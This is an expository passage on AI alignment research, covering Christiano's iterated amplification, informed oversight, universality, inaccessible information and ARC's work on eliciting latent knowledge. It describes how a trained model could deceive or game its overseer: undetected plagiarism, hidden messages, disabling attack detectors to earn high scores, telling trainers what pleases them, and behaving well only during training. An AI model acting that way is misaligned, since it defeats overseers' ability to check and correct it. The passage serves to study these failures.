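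Christiano planned to rely instead on informed oversight and on techniques for improving worst-case performance. The protection that most impressed Yudkowsky was never part of his plan. In informed oversight, a smarter overseer sees enough of the agent's reasoning to notice that an action serves a harmful purpose. The worst-case techniques would find situations where an agent is likely to do harm, or show that there are none. Both problems were unsolved, and Christiano called them hard. If Yudkowsky convinced him that either was impossible, he would be "largely convinced" that his approach was doomed.

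### How fast safety is lost

Yudkowsky argued that perfect copies were unattainable because imitating a performance exactly usually takes more ability than surpassing it. A program that beats Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master, is easier to build than one whose play a scholar can't distinguish from his. A person is far cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could pass for a human under any questioning would need every human ability the questioning could reveal, in addition to its own abilities, and would probably be smarter than anyone alive. Christiano said he totally agreed.

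A plan that relies on exact copies of people is circular. Developers would need the copies to make powerful AI safe, but only a very powerful AI could produce them, and developers would have no reason yet to trust that AI. It might also arrive too late, after somebody had built a more dangerous system that was easier to make.

A weaker model could produce approximate copies, so Yudkowsky asked how quickly safety disappears as the copies get worse. He thought this depended on what kind of error they contain:

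- The copy's output differs from the person's by a small numerical distance. He expected safety to disappear quickly, because a clever adversary can do a lot of damage with small changes.
- The copy behaves exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points. If developers knew that this was the only difference, he thought the guarantee would still be pretty good.
- People can't tell the copy from a human. This gives no protection against any harm that people can't detect.

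Yudkowsky used D for the degree of imperfection in a copy. A D-imitation is a copy of a person with that degree of imperfection, and a DD-imitation is an equally imperfect copy of a team of D-imitations. Iterated amplification requires both, because from the second round onwards it copies teams that already consist partly of copies. He said that the scheme would begin to interest him in practice if both kinds reliably kept the good character of the original people, and if teams of them could do something important before other AI systems caused a catastrophe. He also doubted that a person's decency would survive the strain of belonging to an enormous bureaucracy.

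Christiano answered that the copies could make mistakes "all over the place" without being dangerous, provided that they did no harmful optimisation. They might be too incompetent to be useful, and amplification would then have to fix that, but being less intelligent wouldn't make them misaligned. A reader of the exchange similarly distinguished a harmful plan disguised as a harmless one from a small copying error that nobody notices. This weakens the objection that every imperfection is a threat, but it also means developers can no longer infer that a copy is safe because it resembles a safe person. They have to show separately that it does no harmful optimisation, which again requires informed oversight and techniques for the worst case.

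Low-bandwidth oversight seems to allow exact imitation, because a model might learn such a limited set of responses perfectly. But a commentator who described this version of the plan said that the same difficulty comes up again in later rounds, when the model has to copy an amplified team.

### A million competing predictors

Even if developers had a model powerful enough to copy people exactly, they would need some way to make it do so honestly. Yudkowsky recalled a scheme that Christiano had suggested in conversation:

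1. Train a million capable predictors, diverse enough that at least one of them has accurate prediction as its only goal.
2. Compare their predictions of what a person will do.
3. Where the predictions differ enough, find out what the person really does, and discard the predictors that were wrong.

A dishonest predictor might behave well for years and then make a single harmful prediction. The honest predictor would make a different prediction at that moment, and developers could pause the system and check.

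Yudkowsky estimated how much checking this would take. In his example, an amplified team exchanges about a quadrillion messages, and an attacker succeeds by corrupting a billion of them, or one in a million. A dishonest predictor can achieve this by giving 0.0001 per cent of its probability to bad messages. It has to take that probability away from messages that a person might really send, so each real human response counts very slightly against it. After N responses, the odds against it have grown by a factor of

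1 / (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ ≈ e^(N / 1,000,000)

A million responses multiply the odds by only about 2.7, and reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about seven million. Some dishonest predictors will also do well by luck. Out of a million such predictors, about a thousand could gain a 1,000-to-1 advantage through risky bets, and cancelling that advantage takes another seven million responses. Yudkowsky was not certain, but he thought developers might need all 14 million responses for every bad predictor. Each response takes a person a day, so 14 million would take about 56,000 years of work at 250 days a year.

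Christiano's best guess was that a small, fixed number of responses per bad predictor would be enough. He considered this a tricky mathematical problem, but not a very frightening one compared with the others he faced. He also didn't think that needing a million people would be fatal. He was more worried about the number of predictors, and agreed that he would be "out of luck" if the system ran a million times slower than its rivals. A single network could perhaps represent many predictors, but he had become quite pessimistic about that approach, partly because he thought even a million predictors wouldn't be enough. He said he had offered the scheme as one possible answer, not as a necessary ingredient. By 2018 he put more hope in verifying models and understanding their internal workings.

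Yudkowsky also saw a problem with comparing the predictors. Any exact message from a person is very improbable, so a full comparison would require a table with the probability of every possible message, which no real computer could hold. After a few more minutes' thought, he suspected that a contest between a generator and a judge, like the one in Christiano's mimicry game, might avoid the tables, but he didn't think it would work for imperfect copies. Christiano expected this problem to be either impossible to solve or much easier than the rest of alignment.

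### Slowdown and sparse feedback

Christiano held himself to a stricter standard on speed than his critic Yudkowsky, who suggested that a slowdown of about twenty times might be acceptable. Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed". In the discussion under *Prize for probable problems*, he said he was aiming for an overhead that falls towards zero, as a proportion of the total, as AI systems become more complex. He would be pessimistic if the overhead stayed equal to the unsafe system's own requirements, and would count it as doom if the overhead grew faster than those requirements.

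The standard is hard to meet because amplification makes the overseer slow by design. In ALBA, it isn't practical for the overseer to score everything an agent does, so the agent has to learn from scores on only a few of its many episodes. Christiano called this problem semi-supervised reinforcement learning.

The feedback might have to be very sparse. Suppose that judging one episode costs as much as running the agent for 10,000 episodes. If the overseer scores one episode in a thousand, training costs eleven times as much as it would without an overseer, which exceeds Christiano's limit. To keep the extra cost to 10 per cent, the overseer can score only one episode in 100,000. Such infrequent checks would miss most rare disasters, and Christiano expected to need separate methods for teaching agents to avoid them.

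The supply of human work is also limited. One entrant for the prize argued that producing a reasonable amount of training data would take many experts years of full-time work. H′, the model that stands in for the human in the 2018 design, saves some of this work but has the same weaknesses as any other imitator.

### What the scheme doesn't try to match

For each powerful AI technique, Christiano wanted a safe counterpart that would work nearly as well, which was an easier task than matching every unsafe system. In 2018 he was looking for counterparts to ordinary reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, and to the AlphaZero method, which adds search. He left out abilities that a system gets by copying human experts or delegating work to people, as well as more exotic advantages, such as an AI design found in an alien message.

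To decide whether a problem was within his scope, he imagined replacing the AI with a person who was secure against attack, or with a large group of such people. If the same failure would still occur, he didn't count it as a failure of alignment. For example, a trustworthy person might misjudge a situation or build a dangerous successor by mistake.

Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, had identified a larger limit in 2017. According to her *Current thoughts on Paul Christiano's research agenda*, Christiano acknowledged that ALBA works only for systems that get their abilities from learning, not for those that depend on forms of thinking that are hard to learn, such as search and logic. People might have good reason to expect an AI to be very powerful because it was modelled closely on the brain or evolved in a single large simulated world, yet be unable to explain that power as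 learning. ALBA could then offer no equivalent. Christiano replied that learning was the dominant part of powerful AI and posed much harder safety problems than the other techniques under discussion. He said that when he tried to analyse alternatives such as evolution, he also got stuck on the learning in them.

Wei Dai thought the exclusions weakened the scheme's promise. Cotra's summary had expressed the hope that every trained component would stay aligned and still perform as well as the best unsafe ones, but having to choose between small, safe pieces and large, capable ones seemed to him to rule that out. He said it was like "cheating" to leave out techniques that competitors could still use. He also couldn't tell where the exclusions ended, because a powerful agent trained by reinforcement learning could eventually learn to run any other kind of AI, so matching it might mean matching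 every kind.

Christiano said he meant to match the learning algorithm, not everything an agent trained with it might later decide to do. He conceded that learning from a harmful source was an alignment problem by his own definition, and said he should state his aim more carefully. He awarded Dai $5,000 for a related criticism and the discussion around it.

Christiano's answer makes the goal clearer but much narrower. Even complete success would produce a safe version of only one AI design, and he expected each new technique to bring another alignment problem. People who had solved the present problem "could still easily die" because their AI failed to solve the next. Dai found this hard to reconcile with Christiano's estimate that AI risk would reduce the expected value of the future by only 10 to 20 per cent.

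Creative insight was a harder case because Christiano couldn't exclude it. Dai pointed out that someone who solves a problem after months of thought often can't say where the idea came from, so they can't divide the search for it into questions. He added that an agent trained by reinforcement learning might develop the ability to find such ideas for itself. Christiano replied that if it could, amplification could too, by building a large search from smaller ones, as AlphaZero does.

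Saunders explained how this might work when the solution is a string of binary digits. Trying every string of 40 digits takes about a trillion attempts. But a team can start with short strings and train an agent to recognise which beginnings aren't worth pursuing, and the next team can use that agent to search longer strings. Dai objected that the agent might learn a useful rule without being able to state it, leaving the team unable to apply the rule to a longer string. Saunders suggested also training the agent to estimate how likely each beginning is to lead to a solution, so the team could try the most promising one first. He wasn't sure this would capture every kind of rule. Christiano thought the real difficulty was searching this way without introducing harmful optimisation, and he accepted that this was his problem to solve.

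### What language models add

Current language models combine the methods that Christiano and Yudkowsky were comparing. Developers first pretrain a model to predict human text, which is imitation on a large scale, and then use reinforcement learning to reward good answers. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) allowed for this sequence. He argued that imitation was already a dominant method in machine learning, since translation systems copy translators and image classifiers copy the people who label the pictures. He didn't expect imitation to become dangerous as developers scaled it up, but he thought it might stop working, so that they would have to replace or supplement it.

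Pretraining gives some support to the case for imitation. *Foom & Doom 2*, an otherwise pessimistic essay about alignment, points out that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. If the next letter in a text is "a", the model learns to write "a" in that context. So when a language model writes something, it is almost always because people write such things in similar circumstances. An AI that learned more as a brain does would write it as part of a plan, and would have that plan because of the rewards it had received.

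Language models also show that an imitator can be useful without being an exact copy of a person or smarter than everyone alive. Yudkowsky had worried that any copy weak enough to be safe would be too unintelligent to matter. But the models' errors resemble those of the robot with the blocks. A model that has learned how experts answer questions, without learning what they know, can give a confident but wrong answer. "I don't know" would often be better, but an expert would seldom have given that answer to the same question.

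People also disagree about whether imitation will stay harmless as models become more powerful. In a later online discussion, one participant argued that training a system to imitate people would, in the limit, produce a powerful optimiser that works out how to imitate them. Another replied that existing language models appear to pursue goals only because they imitate people who do. In this second participant's view, the question was whether a misaligned optimiser would emerge before or after models surpass human ability, and the first had offered little argument about the timing, which cannot be determined from today's models.

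Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend imitation against six arguments that it could lead to human extinction, including one that Christiano made in 2016. Their main reason is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they did, so a system that faithfully imitates humans is very unlikely to cause extinction. But a commenter under *Just Imitate Humans?* warned that humans may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and then their imitations wouldn't be either. Iterated amplification puts copies in such circumstances. The historical record covers individuals and ordinary organisations, so it is better evidence about a copy of one person than about a copy of a huge team of copies.

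Reinforcement learning after pretraining brings back the X-and-only-X problem. If developers reward a model for programs that pass a set of tests, they are rewarding X, and the model may keep its human style while its choices increasingly depend on what earned the reward. How much of the original protection remains depends on how far this training has moved the model from the human text it first imitated. Yudkowsky raised the same question about D. Developers often limit the movement by penalizing KL divergence from the pretrained model. This discourages large changes in overall behaviour, but the average divergence can be small even if the model occasionally produces harmful outputs. In Yudkowsky's example, a predictor that moved one millionth of its probability to bad messages would barely increase this divergence.

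Pretraining makes sparse feedback less of a problem, because the model already has many skills before anyone scores its answers. Automatic checks, such as running a program's tests, make further feedback easy to get. But these checks exist only for tasks where a computer can recognise a good answer, and Christiano designed iterated amplification for tasks where a computer can't.

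## Whether an overseer can know what its student knows

On tasks where no computer can recognise a good answer, the overseer has to score the answers. The oversight lemma assumes that an aligned overseer gives safe scores as long as it is more capable than its student, the agent in training. Christiano concluded that this assumption fails, because an overseer that is more capable in general may still miss a consideration that the student noticed and exploited.

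Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicat, 2016) stated the requirement more exactly in *Informed oversight*. The student produces an answer y and receives a score B(y) from the overseer, but the developers care about the answer's true value, U(y). Training is safe if the student can't predict any error in B(y) as an estimate of U(y), because the best way to raise the score is then to do better work. Christiano had discussed this requirement as "adequate oversight". Informed oversight is the problem of meeting this requirement by giving the overseer everything the student has noticed or worked out.

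His example is plagiarism. A student has to write an original critical essay and may use a large library for its research. The overseer could write a better essay itself, but it has time to read only a small part of the library. If the student copies an essay from an obscure book, the overseer may not recognise the copy and so reward it as good work. This is the X-and-only-X problem from the overseer's side, since the overseer can't tell by testing the essay's quality whether the student was pursuing only quality.

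Taylor gives two more cases. In one, the student must fill in part of a Sudoku grid consistently with some complete solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle, but the student may have found a different solution. In the other, the student must draw pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages, and the overseer can't tell which pictures contain one. According to an unsigned comment on *Informed oversight*, a copy of Taylor's article on the reference site Arbital, the Sudoku case is much easier because the student can justify its answer by revealing the full solution and has an incentive to do so. With the pictures, a short proof can show that a hidden message is present but not that there is none, and a student that has hidden a message has no incentive to provide that proof.

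### A toy model with an oracle

In March 2016 Christiano reduced the problem to a toy model in which the only resource used is questions to an oracle. The oracle O is a fixed random function that gives an unpredictable reply to each string of bits, so the only way to learn a reply is to ask for it.

The student receives a question x. It can answer honestly, which takes a search, or cheat by picking a random string z, asking the oracle about z followed by two copies of x, and handing in the reply, O(zxx). The overseer can't tell this reply from an honest answer by looking at it.

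A calculation with small numbers, which are an illustration and not Christiano's, shows how lopsided the contest is. Let x be 4 bits long and z 32 bits long:

| Task | Oracle queries |
|---|---|
| Answer honestly, by searching 2⁴ possibilities | about 16 |
| Cheat | 1 |
| Expose the cheat, knowing z | 1 |
| Expose the cheat by trying every z | up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion |

An overseer with a thousand times as many queries as an honest student would have 16,000, and would find z about once in 270,000 attempts. The extra queries are almost no help here, although a 32-bit hint from the student would be enough.

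### Trying to get the hint

The overseer could get the hint by reading the student's computation. This is easy in the toy model, because a list of the student's queries would include zxx. But a trained neural network doesn't keep a list of labelled steps. Taylor pointed out that the overseer would have to understand something about how the student is built, and she wanted a method that assumed very little about this.

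Developers could instead train a second agent to explain the first, and reward it for any information that changes the overseer's judgement. The explainer gains no reward by protecting the student, but it didn't choose z, so it faces the same search as the overseer. Access to the student's memory would help only if the explainer could interpret the contents, and reading the computation presents the same difficulty.

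The student knows z, and Christiano considered rewarding it for the overseer's approval plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. These two rewards conflict. Suppose a copied essay earns 1 point if nobody notices and nothing if the student confesses, while an honest essay earns 0.9. If a revealing explanation earns a bonus of half a point, the student does best to copy and keep quiet. If the bonus is 2 points, it does best to copy and confess, because an honest essay gives it nothing as interesting to reveal. The student chooses both the action and the explanation, so a large bonus leads it to choose actions that need a lot of explaining.

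Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, tried to fix this by having the overseer use all earlier explanations when it scores an action, and give the bonus only for information it couldn't have worked out from them. The first time the student copies an essay and explains how, it gets both rewards. If it copies the same way again, the overseer recognises the method and gives it neither. Each action is a separate episode, so the student gains nothing by holding back an explanation to protect its later scores.

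Saunders listed three weaknesses. Training becomes harder because the student gets a reward only once for each kind of explanation. A student may also learn to carry out a deception well before it learns to explain it, and until then it is undetectably misaligned. The method also does nothing about deceptions whose explanations don't generalise. In the toy model, learning one z doesn't help the overseer work out the next. The overseer does learn that students cheat in this way, but it can't do much with that knowledge without a record of the student's queries.

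### Rare checks with very large penalties

Saunders also tried to do without the hint in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, which starts from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's principle that a punishment has to grow as it becomes less certain. If the overseer has any chance of catching a cheat, a large enough penalty can make cheating a bad bet.

Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, that a check catches a cheat with probability p, and that the penalty is 1/p. Even if an undetected cheat gets the highest possible score, its expected score is

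(1 − p) × 1 − p × (1/p) = −p

This is always below zero. For the copied essay, the overseer might open one book at random from a library of a million, and the penalty would be a million points. A student that understood the rule would never knowingly copy. In the toy model, the overseer guesses a single z, and the penalty is 4.3 billion points.

The argument depends mostly on the student having "understood the rule", and Saunders assumes that the student models its rewards correctly. A student that learned only by trial and error would copy a million essays, on average, before it was penalized once, and would get close to full marks for all the others. Developers also have to know in advance what kind of evidence would expose a cheat. If they let the overseer consider any text of a given length as possible evidence, some of those texts might persuade it that safe actions are forbidden.

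Even an honest student can't be sure it hasn't broken the rule by accident. Saunders compares an essay on Shakespeare with one on an obscure blog post. So much has been written about Shakespeare that an original essay may happen to resemble many books. If it resembles 50 of them, the check is 50 times as likely to find a match, and the expected penalty is 50 points. Even a 1 per cent chance of this lowers the expected score by half a point, which may be most of what the essay would score. The student then writes about the blog post, although the overseer would have preferred Shakespeare. It also learns to favour actions whose faults, if any, would be especially hard to find.

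Saunders could remove most of these distortions by scaling the penalty to each action's true chance of detection, but that chance is hard to work out. An estimate set too low on purpose still deters deliberate cheating but brings back some of the excessive caution.

Saunders's *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* describes an experiment that people could run. The student has to alter data so that nobody can recover a sensitive fact from it, while changing the data as little as possible. The overseer tries to predict the fact, and the student gets a higher reward when the overseer fails. The student could do well either by removing the fact or by hiding it in a form that this overseer can't decode.

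### Making the student spread its answers

Taylor's own proposal concerns students that have many answers to choose from. If the overseer rates all of them equally and some are bad, nothing stops the student from choosing a bad one. Her *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* scores the student's whole distribution of answers, d, instead of a single answer. Let q be some reference distribution and λ a constant. The student's score can then take the form

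E[B(y)] − λ D(d‖q), with y drawn from d,

where D is the KL divergence, the measure that favoured the block-stacking robot that always failed. This score has a single best distribution:

d(y) ∝ q(y) e^(B(y)/λ)

When q treats all answers alike, the student must give equal probability to answers that the overseer rates equally. If a hundred answers look perfect and one of them is a cheat, the best student cheats 1 per cent of the time. A large λ makes the student imitate q, and a small λ brings back the original problem. Taylor didn't know whether some value in between would always produce both good work and enough spread across answers. She also noted that a bad strategy might come close to the best score.

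Christiano replied that the hardest part was measuring the spread. Developers could train another model to estimate how likely the student was to give each answer, but that model would be no better than the overseer at telling good answers from bad ones, so it couldn't penalise a student for giving only bad answers without also penalising one that gave only good ones. He thought the student in his toy model might keep giving O(zxx) with a random z each time.

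He then noticed that even the ideal distribution might be bad. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and each step has one correct version and 50 versions with a subtle mistake the overseer can't see. Then there is one sound plan and 1,000 plans with exactly one mistake. A student that picks evenly among these would produce the sound plan about once in a thousand attempts. Taylor agreed that developers would have to design the task so that most answers that looked acceptable were good.

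Taylor suggested measuring the spread of the student's possible answers directly by having the student state a probability for each bit before that bit is drawn. For more complex outputs, she proposed computations that can run backwards, which preserve all the information about how the student reached its answer. Christiano objected that this might exclude the hard cases, since they arise when the answer doesn't reveal how the student produced it. Taylor tried allowing limited leftover information and penalizing the student for it, but agreed that this wouldn't work for one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

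### The stakes

Christiano thought that failing to solve informed oversight would probably be a deal-breaker for ALBA, and that the problem might contain all the difficulty of alignment. The failed remedies make the second claim more plausible, since each ultimately requires someone to understand a capable system's reasoning.

In a later note he wrote that by the end of 2016 informed oversight no longer seemed to him the most serious problem. That October he had set out three amplification problems, and he considered at least one of them less tractable than his other research problems. Informed oversight may therefore have dropped in his ranking because he had found worse problems, and not because he had made much progress on it, though this is an inference from the order of his posts.

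He didn't think he could do without it. When he restated the problem in the 2018–19 sequence, he replaced the essay example with one in which the student defends a computer network. The overseer gives a high score whenever no attack seems to have taken place. The student can earn a high score by preventing attacks, or by disabling whatever would have revealed them. Watching every bit that crosses the network doesn't help an overseer who doesn't know what the bits do.

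Wei Dai asked why the overseer couldn't give a low score to anything it didn't understand. The student would then be no more capable than the overseer, but amplification could make up for that later. Christiano answered that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. An AI might recommend a particular design for a particle accelerator based on a physics argument that nobody can follow. An overseer who always refuses such advice gives up a large range of useful actions, and a rival who accepts it gets ahead. By the time the overseer is capable enough to understand those actions, the student will have found others that are even harder to understand.

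Dai then suggested that the overseer could look at past results and approve whatever had worked. Christiano said that this reintroduces the danger, because the student may know why an action only seemed to work. Showing the overseer all the student's training data would not be enough either. Training adjusts the student's parameters over a huge number of examples, and the student learns patterns that it can't state. An overseer with the same data is not guaranteed to find those patterns by explicit reasoning.

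### Universality

By January 2019 Christiano was describing what the overseer needs more generally, as the universality he hoped would protect HCH from misleading messages. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he tried to define it for a question-answering system A and any computation C that is simple enough relative to A. He gave this version a deliberately awkward name, ascription universality, because he expected better definitions to replace it.

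Three sets of beliefs enter the definition. 𝔼¹ contains the beliefs that A reports when asked, and 𝔼² contains the beliefs that an observer could reasonably attribute to C. The third, 𝔼, belongs to the people who have to decide whether to trust A. 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² from their point of view if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. Suppose that A gives a 10 per cent chance that a computer is insecure and C's behaviour implies 80 per cent. If A dominates C, people who learn both numbers should still believe 10 per cent. C's opinion adds nothing, because A has already taken everything useful in it into account.

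No fixed system can dominate every computation, because some computation will always be more sophisticated. Christiano therefore used a family of systems, A[C], that grows with the computation C it oversees. He hoped that A[C] would need to be only slightly more powerful than C. The family is universal if A[C] dominates C for every C, whichever reasonable method the observer uses to attribute beliefs to C.

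When a reader asked for an example, Christiano described a program C that proposes a design for a computer with a backdoor that an attacker could use to take control. If the backdoor would work, then A[C] knows about it. C might still beat A by luck if it relies on an assumption that A considers silly but that turns out to be true. Universality only rules out an advantage that anyone could have expected C to have.

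This condition is much harder to satisfy than it looks. One of Christiano's test cases is a program that makes accurate predictions by simulating, atom by atom, a room with two people in it, Alice and Bob. Some reasonable methods of attributing beliefs would credit the program with detailed beliefs about Alice and Bob, although it represents only atoms. The overseer would have to work out which patterns of atoms are Alice and what she intends. Christiano hoped that the overseer could search for rules that connect the atoms to everyday facts, and that this search wouldn't be much harder than finding the simulation. He called his discussion extremely informal.

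Christiano also acknowledged that he had no precise account of which ways of attributing beliefs are reasonable, and that the definition depends on who is judging, since an overseer has to know every fact the judges know before they can trust it on everything. This conflicts with low-bandwidth oversight, because an overseer that has lost skills such as translation can't be universal from the point of view of a person who still has them. Christiano suggested judging the overseer from a restricted point of view instead. He compared this to learning that you would trust an AI if you didn't know much chemistry. He thought you should then be fairly happy with the AI, even though it might cause a disaster that a chemist would have foreseen. Dai saw no reason yet to trust the restricted judgement.

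Christiano listed systems that people could build, including debate and HCH with tools for inspecting a neural network. He thought that none of them was plausibly universal without further mechanisms.

### Reverse engineering, or something easier

Alex Zhu asked how HCH could match an AI that proved theorems as the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan did, using intuitions he couldn't explain. Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse engineer the AI and reproduce its reasoning. If so, he wrote, an overseer who understands everything in the model is in effect programming it by hand, adjusting it step by step from a random starting point. He doubted that this could compete with ordinary machine learning, whose advantage is that nobody has to understand the result.

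Christiano answered that the overseer has to know only which facts the model knows, not understand everything it does. His example was linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. He thought a fitted line probably doesn't know anything its user doesn't, yet fitting one is far easier than designing it by hand. An overseer may also rely on an intuition simply because of its record of success, but this becomes a problem when the intuition implies further facts that nobody can check against that record. The worst case is a process that gives true answers to earn trust it plans to exploit later, because its record is exactly what an honest process would have.

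Dai raised a different danger that knowing the student's thoughts might not remove. While thinking about something unrelated to deception, the student might happen to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement. Training would reward that line of thought, so the student would repeat it more often. An overseer looking for a plan to deceive it would find none, because training had reinforced the behaviour without the student planning it. Another researcher in the discussion replied that training changes a model gradually, so an amplified version of an earlier model could inspect the whole sequence of later ones, find where the trouble began, and retrain from just before that point. When Dai asked what the inspection would consist of, the answer was that this was the hard part and still a very open question.

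### Inaccessible information

In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) moved the emphasis from the overseer to the questions developers can train a model to answer. Suppose a model predicts very accurately what Alice will say next. It probably represents what she is thinking, because that helps to predict her words. Developers can check its predictions against what she says, but they have nothing to check the model's reports of her thoughts against.

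Christiano calls information accessible if developers can check it using other accessible information, or if the simplest model that answers checkable questions correctly also gets that information right. For example, a model trained to predict the next day might also predict the next month correctly. He calls everything else inaccessible. Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes an imaginary world that has machine learning but not Newton's laws. People there could train a network on a few hundred days of observations and predict the planets' positions well. The network may contain something equivalent to the law of gravity, but people could not learn the law just from seeing that the predictions were good.

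Developers could try to get at the hidden knowledge by training the model to answer questions about it. They would check the answers they can check, and require the rest to be plausible and consistent. Christiano compared two models that might result:

- M* uses its knowledge of Alice to report what she is thinking.
- BAD asks itself which answer will most please the people training it, and gives that answer.

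BAD passes every test that M* passes, because it is good at predicting test results. A weak model might not understand its trainers well enough to do this. A strong one would do at least as well as M*, and might do better, because the truth sometimes looks slightly wrong to people. BAD may also be simpler, since it needs only one rule for replacing the question, while M* needs a way to translate its internal representation of Alice into words. Requiring more consistency doesn't separate the two, because BAD can account for that requirement too.

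The toy model from 2016 has the same structure. The student knows z, but the developers can reward only what they can check, and a misleading answer passes their checks. The information that might be hidden grew from one fact about one action in 2016 to potentially most of what a model had learned about the world by 2020.

Christiano thought that this could give dangerous systems an advantage. He compared people who rely on checkable facts to a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured quantities. Such a company would neglect its code, its research and its customers' goodwill. An AI with some other goal could use everything it knew, as long as progress towards that goal was easy enough to measure. The danger requires only that some ambitious goal be measurable in this way, whereas people need to measure how well things are really going.

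He didn't find it very plausible that amplification or debate could be a complete solution that keeps working as AI improves, because some knowledge would never come up in amplification and so would never reach the distilled agents. The gap between accessible and inaccessible information was an obstruction, in the sense he had used in 2016. He added that he knew of no other approach that made progress on it, and that iterated amplification was still "by far our best concrete alignment strategy to scale up". When Dai asked whether he had become more pessimistic, he said he hadn't and was trying to pin down the hard cases.

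He later saw some hope because BAD seems to do extra work, since it has to determine what is true and then select what to say. Training, he thought, might favour a model that skips the second step. A reader replied that an honest model also has a second step, because many true answers are possible and it has to select which facts to include, how precisely to state them, and how to explain them.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

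When AXRP interviewed Christiano in December 2021, he was at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on this kind of theoretical problem. That month ARC published a report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu that focused on the problem, under the name eliciting latent knowledge. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The owner watches the vault through a camera, but a thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI can predict what the camera will show, and may know that the diamond is gone. The owner wants to train a reporter, an additional part of the system that answers questions about the vault.

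The report distinguishes a direct translator (corresponding to M*), which reports what the AI knows, from a human simulator (corresponding to BAD), which reports what a person watching the camera would believe. If people label the training examples correctly, the two give the same answers in training, and they differ only when the camera footage misleads everyone. The researchers proposed ways to favour the translator, then looked for a case in which each proposal would fail. They considered none of the proposals safe in the worst case.

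ARC's later work approaches the problem through the model's internal structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, available by June 2026, describes the plan and was written by an ARC researcher who doesn't speak for the whole organisation. ARC wants to use a model's weights to estimate how often it would cause a catastrophe, without waiting to see one happen, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The researchers call such an estimate mechanistic, but admit that they have no clear definition of the word. Roughly, the estimate must never rely on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

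The overview illustrates this with an example in which a whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average score of all whole numbers up to 2³⁰. If someone examines 1,000 of them and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, an ordinary sampling estimate treats the rest as similar and gives 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate is based on the presumption that the scores balance out and are unrelated to each other. It therefore counts only the numbers examined and gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. ARC argues that if the presumption is wrong, there is a reason why, and someone could add that reason to the estimate.

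A student that is trying to look good might behave well on every case its overseer tries and badly elsewhere. Any estimate based on those cases would then be wrong, but an estimate based on how the student works might still be right.

ARC has working estimation methods for some simple cases. The best one takes the weights of a basic neural network and estimates its average output on random inputs. Averaged over networks with random weights, it needs less computation than sampling to reach a given accuracy. But training gives a network structure that random weights don't have, and a dangerous behavior would be part of that structure. The researcher writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. ARC has also spent very little time on realistic inputs, such as the questions people put to a chatbot.

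To find the structure, ARC plans to watch a model throughout its training and record each new piece as it appears. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from the finished code except what it does. If a model's weights were like that, inspecting them after training would be hopeless. Similarly, in the toy model, an overseer who saw the query zxx being made would need only one look, whereas one who arrived later might need 4.3 billion.

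Mechanistic anomaly detection is the part of ARC's programme closest to Christiano's original question. It aims to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, such as when an essay is copied or a picture of a diamond passes for a real one. The researcher at ARC thinks a working method would solve both deception and the exploitation of flawed rewards. But he can't say how such a method would work, and nobody has managed to turn the hope into a precise mathematical conjecture. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the work aside while it tries to understand why models do well in training at all.

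## Trained models that fail on unfamiliar inputs

A trained model could be dangerous even if its overseer knew everything it knew and scored every answer correctly, because training adjusts a model only according to how it does on its training inputs. Two models can earn the same scores on those inputs and behave quite differently on others. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing alignment into two problems: giving the model a good training signal, and making sure it never fails catastrophically. Amplification is a way to get a good signal, which doesn't by itself rule out rare catastrophes.

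Developers normally train a model on one set of data and test it on another. DeepMind (2019) pointed out that this measures average performance and says little about the worst case. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the problem at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, calculated how little such testing can guarantee. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, supposes that a model has behaved acceptably on n training inputs, and that nobody has any other information about its failure rate. The chance that it fails at least once in its next m uses is then

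m / (m + n + 1)

A model that has succeeded a million times in training has about a 1 per cent chance of failing at least once in 10,000 uses, and about a 50 per cent chance in a million. If a disaster requires two failures rather than one, Hubinger's simulations suggest that the risk is roughly the square of the original, so 1 per cent becomes 0.01 per cent. But these figures assume that inputs in use come from the same distribution as those in training. A model that can distinguish training inputs from later ones may succeed throughout training and then fail as soon as it is used.

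### Mistakes and unintended goals

Christiano's February 2016 description of ALBA had a paragraph on catastrophic failures, which he expected to handle separately. In a later note, he said that robust learning might not be possible at all. On 1 February 2018, he wrote a whole post about worst-case performance and called its difficulty one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with existing techniques might be impossible.

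In that post Christiano separated two kinds of failure. In a benign failure, a system performs badly because it doesn't know how to handle a new situation. It may act erratically or do what an outside attacker wants. He compared this to a security flaw or to human incompetence, which can be disastrous when the stakes are high but doesn't consistently work against human values. He thought that eliminating all such failures was neither necessary nor possible. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but uses its intelligence to pursue a goal that nobody intended. He considered these failures less likely, more dangerous, and perhaps avoidable even in the worst case.

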